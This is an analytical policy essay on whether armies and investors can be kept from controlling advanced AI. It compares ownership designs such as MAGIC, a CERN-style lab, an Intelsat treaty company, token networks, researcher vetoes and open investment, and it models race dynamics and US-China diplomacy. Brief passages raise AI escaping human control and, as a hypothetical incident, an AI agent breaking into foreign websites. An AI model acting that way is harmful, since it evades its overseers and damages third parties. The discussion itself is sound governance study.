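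Similar promises have held up less well where governments want military research and control the funding. More than 70 German universities and institutes have "civil clauses", mostly voluntary commitments to peaceful research. In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bans such clauses and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. The same year, managers at DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, opened a discussion about whether to allow military research, and opponents started a petition. Altmann and colleagues, who report these cases, campaign to keep the clauses. CERN's rule is in a treaty, so no single government or director can drop it.

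Supporters of a "CERN for AI" would apply the rule to a technology that armies already want, which would be a much harder test than CERN has faced.

### Where AI differs

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often point out that AI is software with many civilian uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes quickly. They also note that people disagree about AI's dangers, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

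The Atomic Energy Act worked by controlling fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make, so whoever owned the plants could decide who got a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, see chips as a promising point of control but recognise that they are harder to detect than radioactive material. They also see no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. Seizing a developer's data centres would do nothing about copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Baker, whom Hatz also cites, is more hopeful that countries could verify an AI treaty if they concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods early.

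In 1946 the government had paid for nearly the whole nuclear industry and was its only important customer, so it had few private owners to compensate. Anthropic alone was worth well over $1 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so a similar takeover of AI companies would be extremely expensive. But Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's business because it had many other customers, while a company that made bomb parts in 1950 had nobody else to sell to.

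Secrecy helped keep private companies out of the nuclear field, but Soviet spies still got into the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz, Ord concludes that even with security like that at Los Alamos, rival AI teams would be close behind. Secrecy also made it harder for the public to judge what the civilian commission was doing on their behalf.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite the differences, because people can learn even from a policy that wouldn't work for AI. That is fair, but the history of one technology can't show which of its features mattered most.

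The dispute over the removable core may be the most useful part of this history for AI developers. A developer can withhold a model that runs on its own servers, as the Atomic Energy Commission could withhold a bomb's core. It has less control over a model on a closed military network, which is more like a bomb with the core sealed inside.

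## Would public, international or decentralised ownership work better?

Public or international ownership would probably keep private investors away from advanced AI much better than it would militaries, because governments, which have armies, would own most of the proposed bodies. Decentralised networks would exclude neither group, because anyone can buy a stake in them.

The international proposals include the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only place in the world allowed to build advanced AI. A "CERN for AI" would be a joint research laboratory, and an "Intelsat for AI" would be a treaty-based company, modelled on one that ran communications satellites. Other proposals would spread control through a network such as Goertzel's SingularityNET, or let researchers veto military uses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would invite investors from all over the world rather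 than exclude financiers.

| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who pays | What keeps soldiers out | What keeps financiers out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Member states | No stated rule | No private company may build advanced AI |
| CERN for AI, if it copies CERN | Member states | Each state equally | Member states | A ban on military work | There are no shares |
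| Intelsat for AI | States, companies and individuals | States, by size of stake | The owners | No stated rule | Private owners have no votes |
| SingularityNET | No single owner | Token holders | Token buyers and users | Nothing | Nothing |
| Researchers' veto | Existing owners | A committee | Existing funders | The committee can block listed uses | Nothing |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, by class of share | Investors | Nothing | Nothing, on purpose |

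### One facility with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that governments create a single AI facility by treaty and forbid everyone else to train models above a computing limit. They suggested 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the cap Aguirre later proposed. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and member countries would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

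The facility would have no internet connection. Its scientists would know only their own part of the work and could go to prison for revealing it. They would start with narrow tools, such as those for medical research, and build general systems only if they could make them safe. Members would share the benefits.

MAGIC would exclude financiers thoroughly, because there would be no private frontier developer to invest in. Armies would lose their commercial suppliers of frontier models, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say whether a member's army could use MAGIC's own models. They also give no voting rule. They would let many countries join the ban but might admit fewer to the most advanced research, for security. Governments with scientists in the project would then know much more than the others and be best placed to capture it.

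One objection is that governments would never agree to this. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, but suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with domestic bans and later turn them into a treaty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That was an easier case, because the makers of those chemicals could sell a substitute, whereas MAGIC would leave frontier developers with no frontier models to sell.

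The proposed limit is also very low now. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) recommends the same limit of 10²⁴ operations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT's original model. Meta used almost 40 times as much for a Llama model whose weights it published in 2024, so many people already have copies of a model that the treaty would forbid anyone to train. Hausenloy and colleagues expected better algorithms to make a fixed limit less useful and would lower it over time, which would help with new models but wouldn't affect copies of old ones.

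### A laboratory like CERN

Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", but it would differ greatly from CERN, which publishes its results and has no monopoly on physics. Others use the label for a large European research programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 Euractiv report that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had signalled support for one such proposal, worth €100 billion.

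A laboratory that copied CERN's rules would give each member state one vote, however much it paid, and have no shares to sell. It would also ban military work, which neither MAGIC nor the Intelsat proposal does. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, John Ellis explains that non-member countries sign cooperation agreements with CERN, promising to use the results only for non-military purposes. An AI laboratory could ask for the same promise, but a country would be more tempted to break it, because its army could use a finished model almost immediately.

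Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that an international laboratory would struggle to keep its secrets. Its staff would come from many countries, and some might have diplomatic protection, so a spy could steal a model before anyone had made it safe. Miotti would address this problem with a closed site that has an isolated network and requires security clearances. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could keep up with private companies.

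Those measures might protect the model but would also stop outsiders from checking whether the laboratory was working for an army. The laboratory could let independent inspectors see its secret work, though its members would have to agree on whom to trust.

The countries that pay most could also capture a laboratory of this kind without winning a vote, by threatening to withdraw their money.

### A treaty company like Intelsat

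The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents it as evidence that governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. The founding governments signed the first agreement only two years after Congress committed the United States to the idea, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969.

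Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes. On some of these, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so with the support of all three, the United States could overrule Europe on these decisions after 60 days. A new agreement in 1973 capped the United States' share of the votes at 40%.

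Intelsat did not exclude military or financial actors. The Pentagon influenced the choice of satellites and wanted to use the civilian network for everything except classified messages. COMSAT, a private company owned half by telecommunications companies and half by the general public, managed the system for its first 15 years. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, as competition grew and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to support it.

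Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs elsewhere unless the project approved them.

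The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies and individuals could buy shares and receive profits but couldn't vote, much like most of DeepSeek's outside investors. The company hired to build the AGI could still gain influence, because the governments would depend on its staff.

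Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. In Forethought's summary of the plan, these also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty omits this requirement. Without it, the United States could make even major decisions alone if private buyers took the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, because it would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%.

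A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a project involving several countries could stop the technology from spreading. Forethought's answer is to give full technical access to only a few founders. The later plan would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could use them alone.

Forethought accepts that military uses make the idea harder to carry out, since the United States would be reluctant to share technology that could help an army. It thinks AI might eventually be able to monitor a shared model and prevent its military use, but calls this far from certain. The draft treaty contains no general ban on military work.

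### Networks that anyone can join

SingularityNET, launched in 2017, is an online marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay with a digital token. Investors can buy the token on cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2024 token holders voted to merge it with the tokens of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, although Ocean left the following year.

Under token voting, people with more tokens have more votes. A hedge fund can therefore buy influence much as it could in an ordinary company, and it can spread its tokens over several accounts to hide what it is doing. It may not need a majority. If the holders of only a tenth of all tokens usually vote, a buyer with slightly more than a tenth could outvote them. Nothing stops an army from buying tokens either, or from paying for a service without voting.

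In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (2018), Goertzel, Anton Kolonin and their colleagues proposed that networks make decisions partly based on participants' reputations, using a method meant to be hard to manipulate. This could make influence harder to buy. But someone would have to decide what earns a good reputation, and a government or investor that influenced those rules could gain a lot of power.

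The network also depends on whoever owns the chips. SingularityNET announced a $53 million investment in computing hardware in 2024. Anthropic's computing commitments by late 2026 were nearly 17,000 times as large. A network without a central owner could still rent most of its computing from Amazon or Google.

### A veto for researchers

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto, which would leave ownership unchanged. Committees could block the transfer or deployment of research for listed purposes, which might include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and mass surveillance of ethnic minorities.

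Their sample university committee has three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. The committee can block a use with five of its eight votes. It must decide within 30 days and publish its reasons, and researchers can appeal. Universities could write such vetoes into their licences, and public funders could require them as a condition of grants.

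Sahoo and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show why ethics reviews fail when nobody has the power to refuse. If *n* people or institutions share responsibility for a decision and α measures how well each one coordinates, the enforceable part of that responsibility in the model is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With six of them and α at 0.95, this is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13%. The model assumes that a veto raises it to 100%, so the calculation illustrates their argument but doesn't show whether a real veto would work.

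Hospitals and universities already have ethics boards that can stop a medical study, so a binding veto has a precedent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also suggests review boards on this model. But as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, medical ethics boards have no say in how others use the published results, and a veto on military AI would have to control that use.

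Sahoo and colleagues say their veto should not apply to publication, to protect free research. But publishing an AI model's weights also makes them available to every army. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the websites hosting such models could attach conditions and limit access, though they recognise that users can copy a model and share it elsewhere.

They also take seriously the objection that a government could capture the committees and suppress inconvenient research. They reply that a narrow list of triggers, mixed membership, appeals and yearly reviews would limit such abuse, and that the alternative is military use with almost no restraint. This is a reasonable case for a university veto, but the largest AI developers don't depend on university licences or research grants, so they would have to adopt a veto voluntarily or a law would have to impose one.

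### Inviting more investors in

Bostrom wants the companies that develop AGI to sell shares to people, charities and governments all over the world, while the host government regulates what they build. Rival countries could buy shares too, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

Bostrom argues that courts already know how to protect shareholders, while a new international body would have untested rules. Wide ownership would also give powerful people a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. A country that owned part of the leading developer might feel less pressure to race against it. Bostrom also thinks his plan could start at once, because it is close to how the industry already works.

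Bostrom argues that it would also be fairer than nationalisation. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8%. Even if every American had an equal share, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the ownership of shares worldwide. That improvement is small, and it reflects the distribution of profits more than control over decisions.

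Votes could be far more concentrated than profits. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares have one vote each, while special shares, which could go to founders and other key parties, have 1,000 each. He says the numbers are only an illustration and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but if 1% of the shares were special, they would carry about 91% of the votes. The founders' special share at Anthropic already has a similar effect.

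People in poor countries would have little influence because they have little money to invest. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but thinks they would probably have even less say over the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a private company. He adds that charities and governments could buy shares on their behalf. This is a good reply to someone who wants to nationalise AI, but it does little for someone who thinks rich investors already have too much power, because Bostrom relies on those investors' self-interest to protect the company.

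### When the largest funder wants military access

Suppose the United States has paid for 52% of an international AI project and wants to use its newest model to plan air strikes.

Under the Intelsat plan, the votes needed to give the Pentagon an account depend on whether that counts as deploying the model. If it does, the United States needs two-thirds of the votes. It has 52%, so it would need another 14.7%. The other eight founders have 15% between them, so it would need almost all of them unless countries that had bought shares also supported it. But if the project has already deployed the model for civilian customers, giving the Pentagon an account might be an ordinary decision, which the United States would win alone.

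If its partners blocked the request, the United States might try to take over the data centres, half of which would be on its soil. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The United States would also need five other founders to agree before it could decrypt the weights. Forethought proposes this encryption only if it is technically feasible. Encryption might not protect a model already running, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them.

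If the United States asked a laboratory with CERN's rules to do military work, the laboratory would have to refuse, because the rules ban such work and would give the United States only one vote. The laboratory would then risk losing US funding that made up more than half of its budget, so its founders would be wise to limit how much any one country can pay.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility of their proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in a neutral country such as Singapore, which would make it harder for the United States to seize. But the United States could still leave the treaty and start training its own models, and other countries would then have much less reason to respect the ban on developing advanced AI outside MAGIC.

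If the United States held 52% of SingularityNET's tokens, it would have a majority in any token vote. Even without a majority, it could pay to use services on the network.

A researchers' committee might have no right to intervene, because an air strike with a human in control may not be on its list of forbidden uses. If the strike would break international law, the committee could block the request with five votes. But if all three researchers on the sample committee voted to allow it because they feared losing American money, every other member would have to vote against it to block it.

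Under Bostrom's model, a 20% limit would prevent the United States from buying 52% of the company, but as the host government it would hardly need shares to influence the company. Bostrom expects it to want full access to the best AI models, and compares AGI companies to defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The US government usually owns no part of such contractors but has great influence over them as their main customer and regulator. A foreign government with 20% of the shares would have no such power, and the United States could forbid the company to sell that government its AI models.

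### What governments have built so far

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, no international organisation ran a frontier AI project, and as far as the public knew, no national government did either. In late 2026, companies still make the leading models, while governments have so far mostly paid for computers and research. Hatz cites researchers who expect many overlapping AI institutions to emerge instead of one world body.

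The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since January 2024. It gives researchers computing power, data and models from government agencies and companies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is one of the partners, so the pilot doesn't aim to keep the military out.

The European Union has a stricter rule for much of its research. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, must focus exclusively on civilian applications. The programme is funding RAISE, a €107 million pilot that connects AI researchers and gives them computing power. But in July 2025 the Commission proposed that the next programme, due to start in 2028, also be allowed to support dual-use research.

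In February 2025, von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, a plan the Commission compared to a CERN for AI. Unlike CERN, the data centres would be partnerships with private companies, so investors could own part of them.

Switzerland has come closer to a publicly owned model. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer. It is much less capable than the best commercial models. No investor controls it, but anyone can download its weights, including armies.

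## Why does competition weaken attempts at exclusion?

An army that wants a frontier model needs only one willing supplier. A developer that refuses loses the business and may not keep the army away from AI, and knowing this makes it harder to refuse. Governments have a similar problem, because a country that keeps its own army from using advanced AI can't stop its rivals' armies from using it.

### One willing supplier is enough

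Suppose five developers could each supply an army with a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The army therefore has about a 67% chance of getting a model, even though each developer will probably refuse.

| Number of suppliers | All refuse, if each refuses with probability 0.8 | All refuse, if each refuses with probability 0.95 |
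|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 8 | 17% | 66% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

For a 90% chance that all five developers refuse, each would need about a 98% chance of refusing. Real developers have been much more willing than that to supply the military. In 2026, eight companies agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The same arithmetic gives each developer less reason to refuse. One developer's refusal keeps the army from getting a model only if the other four also refuse, and the chance of that is about 41%. With eight suppliers, the chance that all the others refuse falls to 21%. A developer might still refuse because it doesn't want to take part in killing people, but it can't honestly promise its employees that refusing will prevent anything.

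Exclusion is even less likely to succeed if developers might publish their models' weights. If one of the five does, the chance of keeping the army away from all five models drops to zero. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of publishing. The chance that a given developer both refuses the army and keeps its weights private is then 72%, and the chance that all five do is only 19%. Exclusion might still delay the army, because a public model may be less capable than the best private ones. A six-month gap between them would delay the army by about six months.

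Investors can also go elsewhere. A sovereign wealth fund that one developer turns away can buy shares in another, which then has more money for chips than the developer that refused the investment.

### Refusing together

If the five developers decided jointly, with the same 80% chance of refusing, the army would go without 80% of the time instead of 33%. If four decided jointly and the fifth decided alone, the figure would fall to 64%, so even one company staying out of the joint decision makes exclusion much less likely.

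Antitrust law may prevent developers from agreeing to exclude certain customers. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to serve a particular customer could count as an illegal boycott. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers can each adopt the same policy independently, and they can generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. But if they jointly refused to serve the Pentagon, they would be relying on the government they had refused not to bring an antitrust case against them.

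Employees have tried to coordinate across companies. After the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The letter was the nearest thing to a joint refusal of military uses, but its signers didn't control the contracts.

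"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had much more senior support. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Their main fear was that AI systems would start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

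Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter and reproduces its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter doesn't mention armies, weapons, investors or ownership. A slower pace could give governments time to make rules about all of these, but even if everyone followed the letter exactly, generals and hedge funds could still control the most advanced AI.

Support was also uneven. In a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic, about 10% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. He noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust problems.

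*Coordinated Pausing* also proposes that developers pause together based on tests for dangerous capabilities, rather than on who is buying a model. In September the state lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest frontier AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their encouragement wouldn't exempt anyone from federal antitrust law.

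Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Investors add to the pressure to compete. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so a slowdown could hurt many people who don't think of themselves as financing an AI race.

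### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less skilled team can catch up by taking risks.

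The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *es* to the team, so its expected gain is *es*ε/μ. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

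For example, with two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases with μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
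| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. When many teams compete under those conditions, the winner is likely to be skilled enough not to take risks.

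The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it cuts safety to stay ahead of the second. If its lead in skill is Δ, it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

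Excluding armies or investors helps in this model if it removes teams or makes them less hostile, but it can also increase the risk by adding a team. If five developers refuse to work with an army and the army starts its own project, there are six teams. With *e* = 1 and nobody knowing any team's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 83%.

The percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, the teams choose once, at the same time, and can't make agreements, inspect each other or attack each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging their projects, and agree to be more careful than they otherwise would be in a race.

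### The United States and China

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and people. President Xi Jinping has chaired the commission in charge of it since 2017. The policy is close to the opposite of military exclusion, and it gives American officials a reason to assume that a good civilian model in China will reach the army. But it doesn't show that every Chinese developer works for the army, and such sharing can work much less well in practice than planned.

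Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion about the United States. The Pentagon insists that developers allow "any lawful use", and the government punished the one large developer that refused. Officials in each country can therefore cite the other country when someone at home proposes excluding the military.

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official descriptions, which are almost identical apart from the name, and neither mentions military use.

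The channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. One likely example is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. On 19 November the governments still had to settle the details, according to Veja's Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

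US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

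Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

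It isn't clear how much further this goes. In a television interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions", but also of "major military actions", and a drone that picks its own target might not count as major. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi saying more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always stays under human control. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

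Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December and could put the military agreement in writing then. But Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, a small lead and high enmity make the leader careless.

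### Should democracies seek a military lead?

Amodei has argued for an entente strategy, in which a group of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI and stay there, at least for a while. They would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the technology's benefits to countries that supported them. Their rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

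Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, but he was not arguing for keeping soldiers away from AI, since his strategy requires the armies of democracies to have excellent AI. He still holds much the same view of foreign rivals. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Amodei warned again about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

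The race model partly supports the entente. If everyone knows who is ahead, a leader with a bigger lead can be more careful. But the methods of getting ahead may also make the rival more hostile. Suppose chip restrictions double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also double enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level is 0.4 in both cases, so the restrictions don't improve safety.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, attacks the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Both countries would then lose, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

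As a reader commenting on Tegmark's essay pointed out, Tegmark's disagreement with Amodei depends on the chance of losing control of AI and the chance of lasting authoritarian rule. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of losing control, holding back brings a 30% chance of lasting authoritarian rule, and there are no other dangers. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should race. If the chance of losing control is 60% instead, they should hold back. Tegmark thinks a reliable method of control is highly unlikely to arrive in time, but neither he nor Amodei can prove whether it will.

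Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for its own AI, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, but could not sell AGI until they showed it was safe. He thinks the United States and China would do this out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow. That is plausible only if both governments believe AGI would escape their control. A government that expected to control it would see a military advantage in going ahead.

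Tegmark wouldn't exclude armies either. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could first spy on a rival's project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then openly hack its data centres, and finally bomb them.

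They write that "attempts to exclude government involvement" can't change governments' desire for military dominance through AI. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. And they think an American programme like the Manhattan Project wouldn't work, because China could see it from space and would attack it or race against it.

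This is a strong objection to exclusion by developers alone. But the plan that accompanies it would give much of the power over AI to soldiers and spies, who would decide which projects were too dangerous to leave alone. It also calls for armies to adopt AI weapons. Because the peace it envisions depends on military control of AI, the plan would do little to reassure someone who fears that control.

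The threat also depends on judging correctly what a rival is doing. The same data centre can train a new model and answer customers' questions, so an attacker might destroy an ordinary business by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish training from ordinary use, and building data centres in remote places to keep cities out of danger. They also want rivals to agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean. These precautions would help, but a country that wrongly thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence might not wait for an inspection.

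In the race model, knowing a rival's skill makes the race more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to reveal more, which can be consistent with the model because the effect depends on what is revealed. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, but proof that the rival is following a safety rule gives the team a reason to follow it too. Inspectors should ideally report whether a project follows the rules without revealing how good its models are. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems might eventually be able to do this by examining secret code and reporting only whether the project complies.

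### What would make restraint last

Rivals are more likely to keep a bargain if they would lose future cooperation by cheating. Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 3 a year while both hold back, and 1 a year if both race. A country that secretly races while the other holds back gets 5 a year until the other finds out. After that, both race forever.

If a violation takes one year to discover, holding back is the better choice for a country that values next year's benefit at least 50% as much as this year's. The threshold rises to about 71% if discovery takes two years, and 84% if it takes four. Slow detection therefore makes an agreement fragile even between patient governments, and violations of agreements about software are slow to detect.

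This logic could fail entirely for advanced AI. If two years of secret work gave one country a permanent advantage, the other could not punish it afterwards. A bargain would then have to limit something slow to build and hard to hide, such as very large data centres, so that a cheater could not finish before anyone noticed.

Countries also find it easier to give up things they don't much want. Neither Trump nor Xi gains anything from an AI that starts a war by itself, so a promise to keep humans in command of major operations could survive a lot of distrust. A promise to keep the best models away from their armies would be far less stable, because each would suspect the other of breaking it and have a strong reason to break it first.

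For developers in one country, a law that applies to all of them is a better option than a bargain. A ban by Congress on a military use would bind less scrupulous American suppliers too. A law limiting investors' votes in every American developer would stop any of them from raising money by offering more control. But both laws would leave foreign developers free to offer what American ones couldn't, and opponents would certainly bring up China.

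## Who holds power if soldiers and investors are kept out?

If soldiers and investors don't control advanced AI, the people who founded and run its developers most likely will. Voters can remove the president who commands the armed forces, and shareholders in an ordinary company can replace its chief executive. Neither voters nor public shareholders can remove Anthropic's founders, who have most of the votes despite owning about a tenth of the company. An international body could take control instead, but governments haven't set one up.

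### Should a company decide how an army uses AI?

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Congress should decide what the government may do with AI, because voters elect it. The Pentagon decides how to fight within those laws and answers to an elected president. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, isn't accountable to voters in either way, so Thompson doesn't think he should be able to rule out uses that the law allows.

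Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who points out that even a simple limit needs someone to interpret it. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide whether defence includes stationing an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Luckey wants voters to be able to remove that person. He has an interest in looser limits on weapons, but he is right that a company interpreting such a clause would be making military policy.

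According to Semafor, Sam Altman says he is terrified by the idea of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government. But he also promised that OpenAI wouldn't carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. So he too would sometimes put his own judgment above Congress's.

It isn't clear how much military policy Anthropic wants to make. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He may have meant the commercial terms, which are stricter than those for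 Claude Gov.

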